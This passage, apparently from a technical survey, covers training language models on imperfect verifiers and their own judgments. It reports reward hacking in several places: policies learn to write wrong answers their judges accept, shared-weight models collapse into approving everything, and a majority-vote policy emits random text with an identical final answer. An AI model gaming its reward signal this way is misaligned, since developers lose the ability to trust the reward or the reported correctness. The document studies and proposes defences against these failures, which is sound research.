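Cobbe and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern, with accuracy falling beyond about 400 candidates. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that helps explain it. The accuracy a system can reach with an imperfect verifier depends on how the verifier behaves near a false-positive rate of zero, that is, on the highest-scoring answers. Tests that use little computing power can't predict this.

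A judge that outputs only "yes" or "no" does not rank the answers it accepts, so selection picks among them at random. Zhou tested this selection method with Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and judged them itself. Hidden tests showed which programs worked. The judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that worked when there was one program per problem, and 58.8 points higher when the judge chose from 16.

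Choosing accepted programs automatically raises the acceptance rate, so the wider gap proves little by itself. The share of working programs matters more, and it rose only from 27% to 29%. Zhou's figures for single programs imply that the judge accepted roughly 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. At those rates, keeping only accepted programs should have raised the correct share from 30% to about 46%. The actual gain was probably smaller because the judge mostly accepted programs for easy problems and was little help in choosing between programs for the same problem.

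### How training differs from selection

Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning changes how often the generator writes each answer, so a mistake that starts at 1% can become the usual answer. Many training methods, including DPO, limit this by penalising a policy for moving away from the original generator. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, s(y) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under such a penalty gives y a probability proportional to:

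π₀(y) × exp(s(y) / β)

In the example above, suppose correct answers score 0.90, ordinary mistakes 0.30 and the rare mistakes 0.99. With β = 0.05, the rare mistakes grow from 1% of answers to about 11%, and almost all the rest are correct. With β = 0.02, the rare mistakes grow to 64%. Moderate training therefore nearly eliminates ordinary mistakes, but more training makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

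These calculations assume that the scores stay fixed. If the generator and judge share weights, training can also change the scores, so the reward may rise even if the answers stay the same.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training on a fixed verifier reduces correctness. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic check supplies the reward. The paper assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and that each update follows the exact gradient of the expected reward.

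Let A be the share of the policy's answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then A(1 − q). If training raises A from 0.60 to 0.70 and q from 0.30 to 0.50, the share of correct answers falls from 0.42 to 0.35. In general, correctness falls whenever:

A × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of A)

Whether q increases depends on how answers of different kinds share the model's parameters. Let g_C, g_W and g_R be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. Then q increases if:

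(g_W − g_C) · (g_C − g_R) + q × |g_W − g_C|² > 0

The term containing q is never negative. It arises because accepted wrong answers influence each update in proportion to their number. The other term is positive when a step that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over correct ones.

In the simplest case, a policy chooses between three answers, one of each kind, and each has its own logit. The condition then becomes −1 + 2q > 0, so the accepted wrong answer gains probability relative to the correct one only if it is already more likely. In a language model, one update affects many answers at once. If it raises the probability of accepted wrong answers faster than that of correct ones, their share can grow even if it starts much smaller. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness fell throughout training when q started at 0.5, rose and then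 fell when q started at 0.3, and rose when q started at 0.1.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the others wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had designed the task to invite this failure and had first trained the model on examples that included copied hints, so the result shows how much damage a verifier's blind spot can do, but not how often it does.

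Moya and colleagues prove that the training record couldn't have revealed the problem, because the verifier would have given the same rewards if every accepted answer had been correct. To fix this, they check some accepted answers and adjust each update to make the known mistakes less likely. They remove any part of the adjustment that would change how fast acceptance grows, so that making accepted wrong answers less likely makes correct ones more likely. The policy reached 97.2% correctness when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

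*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments in which the researchers chose the verifier's errors. Depending on the pattern of errors, the policy learned more slowly, stopped improving early or collapsed. The verifier's overall error rate didn't predict which. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to a plateau or collapse. The policy can't trigger systematic errors that depend on the question, and these gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm.

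### Training on a model's own approval

Zhou's main experiment tested how far a judge's approval can diverge from correctness during training. It used the judge directly instead of training a separate verifier. In each round, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions and judged each answer without a reference answer. Zhou then paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. After training, Zhou compared the policy's final answers to test questions with the known answers, which neither the policy nor the judge had seen.

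Zhou switched off the usual reasoning of the policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, and told it to return only a final answer and a short explanation. This kept its accuracy near 20%, so there were many wrong answers the judge could accept. On all 1,319 test questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five training rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy did not change significantly.

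To rule out that a more lenient judge could explain these figures, Zhou had the original judge assess the policy's wrong answers from before and after training, on a sample of 128 questions. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had become more convincing to it. The wrong answers it accepted after training were neatly structured, with faulty arithmetic. They were also shorter on average than before, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the increase.

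Zhou also repeated the training with known answers in place of the judge's verdicts. The gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, which shows that the judge's verdicts caused the divergence. But even with these perfect labels, accuracy rose by only about three points. The policy could learn very little in such a short training run, so the flat accuracy under the judge's verdicts is weaker evidence against self-labels than it appears.

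How large the gap can get depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a share p of answers is correct, and the judge accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, then:

gap = pa + (1 − p)b − p = (1 − p)b − p(1 − a)

The gap can't exceed 1 − p, which it reaches only if the judge accepts everything. The table shows how close the gap came to this limit in four settings, where p is the accuracy before training.

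| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, GSM8K, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, GSM8K, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, GSM8K variant, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
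| 4 billion parameters, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

Zhou describes the limit as a falsifiable prediction, but it follows from the definitions as long as accuracy doesn't fall. The useful finding is that the gap came close to its limit when accuracy was low. A small gap doesn't mean the judge is reliable. The judge in the third row still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and its gap was small because there were fewer of them.

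The divergence also didn't happen in every run. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### Other judges and answering first

A different judge might notice mistakes that the policy's own judge misses. Zhou had several other models assess the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers.

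| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

All the judges accepted more wrong answers after training, although the increase for Llama was fairly small. Using the three-judge panel as the reward made this worse. The panel accepted 73% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 41%, and a larger judge not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

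Making the judge answer the question itself was far more effective. A prompt that told Qwen3-4B to recompute the answer left its false-positive rate at 72%. When the model had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, the rate fell to 1.2%. Having the judge solve the question without seeing the policy's answer worked about as well, with the judge accepting 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones.

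This remedy worked so well partly because the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning switched off, solved about 20%. A developer with such a strong judge could simply use its answers as the known solutions. On the coding problems, answering first reduced the best-of-16 gap of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 37.8 to 22.7 points, but slightly increased the gap of the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

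When Zhou used the judge's independent answers as the reward, that reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same. The method requires a final answer that a program can compare, so it doesn't apply directly to essays or proofs.

### Gains from frozen judges

Simonds and colleagues obtained real improvements using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, again without a separate verifier. Their clearest result comes from Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, (7 × 3) − 2 makes 19 from 2, 3 and 7. A judge only has to do the arithmetic and check which numbers appear, which is much easier than finding the expression.

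Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with its own verdicts as the reward, and it improved by about 20%, as much as it did with a program that checked solutions exactly. This happened only with the most explicit of four judging prompts. With each of the other three, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the reward stopped tracking correctness. All four prompts worked well early in training, so a short test would not have identified the good one. The researchers could compare the prompts because they had an exact checker, which a developer who relies on self-labels would usually lack.

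On a set of fairly simple integrals, the same model wrongly accepted about 10% of incorrect solutions and wrongly rejected about 10% of correct ones. The policy still improved throughout training, though the false-positive rate gradually increased. Some of the apparent false positives were correct solutions in a format that the checking program couldn't read.

In another experiment, the model trained on 9,000 integrals it had generated itself. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. Simonds and colleagues report this as an 8% improvement, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the gain is fewer than two additional solutions. Performance then levelled off, and they suspected the unchanging judge was the cause.

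A judge doesn't have to be better at the task than the policy. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning improved from 50% to 67% on the exam with GPT-4o as the judge, although GPT-4o scored only 42%. GPT-4o was also less sensitive to the wording of the judging prompt. This fits the earlier finding that models are better at judging other families' answers than their own.

These results are compatible with Zhou's. Simonds and colleagues chose tasks on which checking is easier than solving, passed only the final answer to the judge and, for Countdown, refined the prompt until it resisted exploitation. Zhou's policy answered without reasoning, and its judge was given a plausible solution that it could check only by solving the problem again.

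### Gains that do not carry over to new questions

A judge that helps on one task can do harm on another. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) studied this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A policy wrote four answers to each question, and a frozen Gemini model scored them. Lin then trained the policy with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The scores came from another model, so they weren't self-labels, and Lin didn't train a separate verifier.

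On MathVista, a set of maths questions with images, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 75.0% on the training questions and from 65.0% to 73.0% on new ones. On MMMU, which covers 30 subjects, Lin tried six combinations of policy and judge. Average accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 points on new ones.

The judge only partly explains this result. Training on correctly ordered pairs raised accuracy on new questions by just 0.8 points, so even perfect labels led to little improvement beyond the training questions. The test also had only 200 new questions, so 1.4 points is about three questions.

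When Lin kept only the pairs in which the preferred answer had a high score, accuracy on new questions rose by 1.0 point on average and was higher than with unfiltered pairs in all six combinations. In one combination, stricter filtering raised the share of preferred answers that were correct from 52% to 87%, while filtering by the difference between the two scores lowered the share to 47%. A large difference may only mean that the rejected answer is very bad, but DPO still makes the preferred answer more likely.

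### When generator and judge share weights

Using one set of weights for the generator and the judge saves memory and lets the judge improve alongside the policy. But it gives training an easier way to increase the reward. If θ stands for the shared weights, π_θ(y) for the probability of answer y and s_θ(y) for its score, the slope of the expected reward is:

Σ s_θ(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇s_θ(y)

The left-hand sum makes high-scoring answers more likely. The right-hand sum raises the scores of answers the model already writes, and it would be zero if the judge were frozen.

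Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and its judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. The average reward is 0.65. If the model learns to write good answers 80% of the time, the reward rises to 0.80. If the model instead learns to output "yes" for 95% of all answers, the reward rises to 0.95 but the answers stay the same.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call the extreme form of this "always-yes collapse". They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions such as keeping to a length limit or including a certain word. A stronger model had turned each prompt into a checklist, and the reward depended on how many items the judge marked as satisfied. They measured progress with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. When the policy and judge shared weights without safeguards, the reward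 rose, but the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 updates.

Freezing the judge prevented this, but a frozen copy of the starting model didn't help either. After 200 updates on its verdicts, the policy scored 73.8%. When the frozen judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from another developer, the policy scored 85.0% after 500 updates. Training with exact checks gave a score of 88.9%.

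Dash and colleagues added two safeguards to the shared-weight version. The model also trained as a judge, partly on checklist items with known labels and partly on its own recent answers. For the recent answers, it judged each item several times. An item became a positive example if at least 75% of the verdicts were "yes" and a negative one if at most 37.5% were. Items in between received no label.

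The other safeguard was a penalty on "yes" verdicts. It applied to items that had received at least one "yes" in answers that failed the checklist as a whole. In these cases the judge may be too lenient, whereas a penalty on every "yes" would also discourage correct approvals. The full objective was:

generator reward + λ_v × (reward for correct judging) − λ_p × ("yes" rate on the selected items)

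| Training setup, after 100 updates | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Known labels, 3 verdicts per item, λ_p = 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Known labels, 3 verdicts per item, λ_p = 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Known labels and recent answers, 3 verdicts per item | 76.3% |
| Known labels and recent answers, 8 verdicts per item | 77.0% |

The safeguards turned a large loss into a small gain. With 541 prompts, a score near 75% has a standard error of almost two points, so the differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. All four versions also used known correctness labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can safely share weights with its judge when no such labels exist.

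### Majority votes as labels

A policy can also train on agreement among its own answers, without a judge or a verifier. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each question and rewarded the ones that matched the most common final answer. They trained it separately on each of three sets of maths problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets.

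With each of the three training sets, the trained model's peak accuracy was about twice the original model's accuracy. With two of them, it matched the best results from training on known answers. With DAPO, the third and hardest, the model reached 75% of the final performance that known answers gave. Early in training, the model improved about as fast with majority votes as with known answers. This is some of the best evidence that a model can improve considerably without correctness labels, although it all comes from one model that already specialised in maths.

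After roughly 400 to 600 updates on DAPO, test accuracy collapsed while the reward jumped. The policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Because its answers always matched, it earned the highest possible reward. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy on a small set of labelled questions peaks, which again requires some known answers.

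The damage can begin long before such a collapse. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes and found that the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the majority answer stayed right about 70% of the time. A wrong majority can still produce mostly correct rewards if the policy's answers vary. Suppose the right answer is 12, and 10 of 32 answers are 15 while the other 22 are various wrong numbers. Those 22 correctly receive no reward, so 69% of the rewards are correct. If training makes the policy answer 15 in 30 of the 32 cases, only 6% are correct.

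CoVerRL tries to catch such shared errors by training one model as both generator and verifier. The generator writes 32 solutions to each question, and the verifier checks up to eight of those with the majority answer. The question stays in the training data only if the verifier accepts more than half of them. The verifier then trains on solutions with the majority answer, labelled "correct", and an equal number of checks of a solution with the rarest answer, labelled "incorrect". Its labels come from votes rather than yes/no scores. The model also learns to revise solutions that the verifier rejects.

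On MATH500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on its own solutions rose from 54.0% to 86.5%, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base's rose from 55.8% to 81.2%. Part of the increase came from better solutions. Qwen2.5-7B's first attempts were right 50.1% of the time before training and 76.8% afterwards, so a verifier that accepted every solution would have improved by almost 27 points. Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts were about 4 points more accurate than accepting every solution before training, and about 10 points more accurate afterwards. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, its verdict accuracy rose from 12.9% to 58.8%, but rejecting every solution would have been right about 85% of the time.

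During Qwen3-1.7B-Base's training, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it continued to reject only about 5% of correct ones. The verifier also became better at judging solutions that the model hadn't written, with Qwen2.5-7B's score on maths solutions from RewardBench rising from 49.7% to 60.9%.

CoVerRL raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 4.7 to 5.9 percentage points over majority voting alone, depending on the model, when the model could revise an answer it had rejected. On first attempts, the gain was 2.7 to 3.8 points. When Pan and colleagues froze the verifier role, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's first-attempt accuracy on MATH500 was 64.6%, about the same as with majority voting alone, compared with 69.0% for the full method.

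When Pan and colleagues combined majority votes with an existing training method that doesn't balance the two labels, the verifier learned to reject almost every solution, and the policy's accuracy collapsed too. In another version of the training, the verifier didn't reason before its verdict. It soon wrote little more than "the answer is correct" or "the answer is wrong", and was considerably less accurate. A yes/no score also involves no written reasoning, so a developer who replaced CoVerRL's written checks with yes/no scores might lose much of the improvement.

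## Checking the verifier and improving its labels

A verifier can do well on ordinary answers because it assesses correctness, or because it has learned surface features that usually accompany correctness. A developer can distinguish these cases by testing the verifier on answers that have these features but are wrong, or lack them but are right. These tests require some correctness labels, but far fewer than ordinary verifier training does. They also help the developer choose how to improve the self-labels, because each method removes only some kinds of error.

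### Tests for reliance on surface features

The table shows what the main tests can reveal in the earlier tidiness example, where 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones are tidy. It compares a verifier that recognises correctness perfectly with one that outputs 1 for tidy answers and 0 for untidy ones.

| Test | Verifier that recognises correctness | Verifier that recognises tidiness |
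|---|---|---|
| Make a tidy answer untidy without changing its content | Score stays the same | Score falls from 1 to 0 |
| Add one decisive error to a tidy correct answer | Score falls | Score stays the same |
| Measure AUROC among tidy answers only | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Compare AUROC with that of a classifier given only tidiness | 1.0 against 0.7 | 0.7 against 0.7 |

Real verifiers fall in between. For the rewording test, a developer can compare the changes in score with the usual gap between correct and wrong answers to the same question. Suppose the gap is 0.30 and rewording typically moves a score by 0.20 in either direction. If the changes are independent and normally distributed, rewording both answers would reverse the order of about one pair in seven. The average change would still be close to zero, so the developer should also look at individual changes. Someone has to check that the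 rewording preserved correctness, because a language model may fix or introduce a mistake while rewriting.

For the decisive-error test, the developer changes one sign or number in a correct solution and carries the change through to the final answer, so that the verifier can't catch the error just by noticing that two lines disagree. If the correct version scores higher in only about half of the pairs, the verifier can't detect these errors. A much higher share is less conclusive, since planted errors may be easier to detect than the generator's own. The developer can therefore also repair the mistakes in the generator's wrong answers and see whether the scores rise.

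Measuring AUROC within bands of answers with similar length or style requires no rewriting. If a verifier's AUROC is 0.80 overall but only 0.55 among answers of similar length, most of its apparent skill comes from length or something that varies with it. Such a verifier is little help in choosing between answers of similar length, though the result doesn't prove that length itself affects the scores. Narrowing the bands reduces the remaining differences in length but leaves fewer answers in each band.

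The developer can train a classifier to predict correctness from surface features alone, such as length, number of lines, bold text and hedging words, and compare its AUROC with the verifier's. Adding the verifier's score to the classifier's inputs then shows whether the score improves the prediction. If the classifier's AUROC is 0.70 with or without the score, the score adds no information about correctness beyond the surface features.

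The same kind of classifier can also learn to predict the verifier's scores. This requires no correctness labels, so the classifier can be trained on thousands of answers. If surface features predict the scores much better than they predict correctness, the verifier probably gives those features too much weight. The classifier can't detect reliance on a feature that the developer didn't include.

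### How much a small audit can show

The number of correctness labels limits how small a problem these tests can detect. If a verifier accepts a share r of n wrong answers, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is approximately:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

With 200 wrong answers and a measured rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be from roughly 14% to 26%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,540 wrong answers. If the generator is right 90% of the time, a developer has to label about 2,000 randomly chosen answers to find 200 wrong ones.

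*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* uses the same formula to justify a budget of 200 labels, which gives a margin of error of 7 points when accuracy is near 50%. This is precise enough to tell whether a verifier is much better than chance, but often not whether a repair helped.

The formula also assumes the answers are independent. Suppose the 200 wrong answers are ten attempts at each of 20 questions, and the verifier's decisions on attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The sample then carries about as much information as 54 independent answers, and the interval widens to 9–31%. Labelling one or two answers to each of many questions is therefore more informative than labelling many answers to a few.

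Testing two verifiers on the same answers makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the original verifier accepts 40 of 200 wrong answers and a repaired one accepts 30. If each were tested on a separate sample, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of 7.4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Now suppose both were tested on the same sample, and the repaired verifier rejected 12 answers that the original accepted and accepted 2 that the original rejected. The margin would then be 3.6 points, which is smaller than the difference.

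Even if a verifier rejects all 200 wrong answers in a test, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. In the earlier best-of-N example, mistakes that made up 1% of all answers were enough to ruin selection from 100 candidates. A developer who plans to use best-of-N selection should therefore label some of the answers that the verifier selects. A random sample is still necessary, because the selected answers don't show how the verifier treats ordinary ones.

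### Asking the same judge repeatedly

Repeating a yes/no question removes errors that vary from run to run. Suppose a judge accepts one wrong answer 30% of the time and another 99% of the time because it consistently overlooks the second answer's flaw. If an answer must pass five independent runs, the first has a 0.2% chance of passing and the second a 95% chance.

*Self-Verified Distillation* combines repetition with different questions in the three-stage filter described earlier. Asking different questions can remove some systematic errors if an answer that misleads the judge at one stage is rejected at another.

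In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote eight solutions to each question, checked each solution five times per stage, and trained on those that passed every check. The table shows the model's accuracy on two sets of competition problems after training on these solutions, on unfiltered solutions, and on solutions that passed a single correctness question five times.

| Training data | AIME26 | HMMT |
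|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Unfiltered solutions | 62.3% | 41.0% |
| Passed one question five times | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Passed three stages five times each | 69.3% | 46.0% |

On programming problems, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse than the original, while training on solutions filtered by the judge's verdicts improved it, so the verdicts were useful there too.

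The staged version required 15 favourable verdicts instead of five, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of asking different questions from the effect of stricter filtering. In the final stage, the judge is also instructed to work out its own solution and compare it with the answer, which may account for part of the gain.

Repetition alone had uneven effects. Accuracy on AIME26 was 61.0% with one or three runs per stage and 69.3% with five, while accuracy on HMMT rose only from 44.7% to 46.0%. When the model wrote just one solution per question, five runs gave worse results than one on AIME26, probably because too few solutions passed. Both tests contain few problems, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

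The method requires no correctness labels for filtering, but the researchers used labelled validation problems to choose which version of the trained model to keep. Each run through the three stages takes four calls to the model, including two to infer the question from the answer and compare it with the original. With eight solutions and five runs, the total is up to 168 calls per question, or about 8.9 million for the 53,125 maths questions in the experiment.

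These experiments trained a generator. Training a verifier also requires examples of wrong answers, and a single rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. A developer might therefore get better results by using the share of favourable verdicts on each answer as a soft label.

### Combining several models

A different model may detect an error that one judge always misses. Combining models works best when the more accurate ones get more weight, but measuring their accuracy normally requires correctness labels. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a system that estimates accuracy mainly from how often the models agree. Its method comes from weak supervision, the study of how to combine unreliable labels from several sources.

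Let p be the share of correct answers. Let a_i and b_i be the rates at which model i accepts correct and wrong answers, and let d_i = a_i − b_i. If the models' errors are independent, the covariance of two models' verdicts is:

C_ij = P(both accept) − P(i accepts) × P(j accepts) = p(1 − p) × d_i × d_j

With three models, the unknown d₂ and d₃ cancel:

p(1 − p) × d₁² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃

For example, suppose p is 0.5 and the covariances are C₁₂ = 0.06, C₁₃ = 0.03 and C₂₃ = 0.02. Then d₁² = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, so d₁ is 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.4 for the second model and 0.2 for the third. The equations would still hold if all three values were negative, so the method also has to assume that most of the models are better than chance.

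Weaver solves these equations approximately for many models at once and combines their verdicts using Bayes' rule. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a/b, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b). Suppose the three models accept 80%, 70% and 60% of correct answers, and 20%, 30% and 40% of wrong ones. If the odds start even and only the best model accepts an answer, they become 4 × 0.43 × 0.67 = 1.14, which is a probability of 53%, whereas a majority vote would reject the answer.

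Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method, Weaver, used 33 prompted judges and reward models to choose among 100 answers by Llama 3.3 70B. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 68.4% for the first answer, 72.2% for majority voting and 87.7% for Weaver. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%.

Weaver uses correctness labels for answers to 1% of the questions to estimate p and choose a threshold for each model's scores. In one comparison, average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold of 0.5, 84.5% with labels for 1% of questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%. The researchers had also excluded reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on labelled training sets. Many of the remaining reward models had learned from human preferences, so Weaver's results don't show what a model can achieve by judging alone.

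Lee and colleagues' method, FUSE, requires no correctness labels. It estimates p from the agreement among three models at a time. If the models' errors are independent, the three-way covariance of models i, j and k divided by the covariance of i and j depends only on k. FUSE therefore makes the verdicts look as independent as possible by choosing the threshold for each model so that this ratio varies least as i and j change. It then uses each group of three models to estimate the probability that each answer is correct, averages the estimates, and fits a weighted combination of the original scores to them.

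The table compares how often several methods selected a correct answer in Lee and colleagues' tests. Weaver had labels for 5% of the questions. The first two rows are averages over five benchmarks.

| Generator and questions | Random answer | Majority vote | Plain average of scores | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, five benchmarks | 63.1% | 67.6% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
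| Llama 3.1 8B, five benchmarks | 43.4% | 52.3% | 60.1% | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | Not reported | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, olympiad problems | 53.3% | 57.7% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% |

FUSE matched Weaver without using labels, but its advantage over simpler methods depended on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it was only about two points better than picking an answer at random, even though every question had at least one correct answer among the 50. On the olympiad problems, where the models were about equally good, it did no better than a plain average.

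FUSE's main cost is running many models. Scoring 100 answers with 33 models takes 3,300 evaluations per question.

### When the models share errors

The equations can't distinguish correctness from another property that the models agree on. If three models all accept exactly the tidy answers in the earlier example, each covariance is 0.24 and the calculation gives d = 0.98, which would make the models almost perfect, but the actual value is 0.4. FUSE's check for independence might not reveal this, because three models that judge tidiness with independent errors would satisfy the equations exactly, with tidiness in place of correctness.

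Real judges share errors. Before training, the three judges on Zhou's panel all accepted the same wrong answer 44% of the time, compared with about 24% if their errors had been independent. Part of this overlap arises because some questions are harder for every model, but a panel's unanimous approval is still much weaker evidence than the formulas suggest.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that adding models eventually brought little improvement, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples. Models from different developers, trained on different data, are more likely to have different weaknesses. The verifier's developer can check for shared weaknesses by labelling a small random sample of answers and measuring how often the models accept the same wrong ones. Labelling only the answers the models disagree about would miss any errors they all share.

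### A small verifier trained on combined scores

Running dozens of models on every answer usually takes too much compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single verifier with about 400 million parameters on Weaver's estimated probabilities. This is ordinary training on soft labels, except that the labels come from an ensemble instead of one judge. The verifier reads the question and answer together and outputs a score.

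They report that it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance. If this is a share of accuracy, random selection would already keep about 60%, since it was right 42.9% of the time on the difficult science questions in their main example, compared with 72.1% for Weaver. That would make 98.2% less impressive than it sounds, though it would still preserve most of Weaver's improvement over random selection.

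Producing and scoring 100 answers to a question took 35.35 exaFLOPs with Weaver (an exaFLOP here is a billion billion arithmetic operations) and 1.01 with the small verifier, a reduction of about 97%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' figure of 99.97% probably refers to the compute used for verification alone, since most of the 1.01 exaFLOPs goes into writing the answers.

A model of this size is unlikely to solve graduate-level science questions, so it may instead have learned cues that accompany high ratings from Weaver. It was trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%. If answers to the same question appeared in both parts, the verifier could also have memorized which answer Weaver rated highest. The tests for surface features would be especially useful here, as would a test on a new subject. Lee and colleagues warn that a fixed verifier like this one may fail when the questions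 change.

### Using a second model's surprise

A second model can provide a signal without giving a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the generator's answer and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same words. If p_t is its probability for token t of an answer with T tokens, its surprise is:

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t)

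For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the result is 2.9. It would be 1 if the second model gave every token a probability of 1. Gorbett and Jana also measure the average entropy of the second model's predictions, which shows how uncertain it was about the next token, regardless of which one the generator chose.

The experiments covered seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points.

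| Signal from the second model | MMLU | TriviaQA, with source text | TriviaQA, without source text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Surprise | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Agreement with an answer it writes itself | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

The yes/no scores were close to chance on three of the four tests, which is a reason to be cautious about training on them. Phalod's yes/no results for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge were much better. Surprise and entropy take about as much compute as a yes/no score and were more informative. Having the second model write its own answer worked best, particularly on GSM8K, but it takes longer and requires answers that a program can compare.

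The signal disappears when both models make the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, its surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85 on the same answers. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that they had the same gaps in knowledge. On MMLU, though, the signal worked well between models of similar size from different families.

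Surprise also depends on wording, because the second model may assign a low probability to a correct answer that it would have phrased differently. A verifier trained to predict surprise could learn to score answers higher for matching the second model's style. It may be safer to use surprise to decide which self-labels to discard or send to a human.

### Showing the judge a reference solution

A judge that can't find an error by itself may find it by comparing the answer with a correct solution. In ordinary verifier training, the reference solution determines only whether an answer is right or wrong. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) also use the solution to teach the verifier where the error is.

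The same model runs with two prompts. The "teacher" gets the problem, the attempted solution and the reference solution, while the "student" gets only the problem and the attempt. The student writes feedback and a verdict. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards those the teacher would assign at the same point in the text. The student also receives a reward for verdicts that match the known answer. After training, the student works as a verifier without the reference solution.

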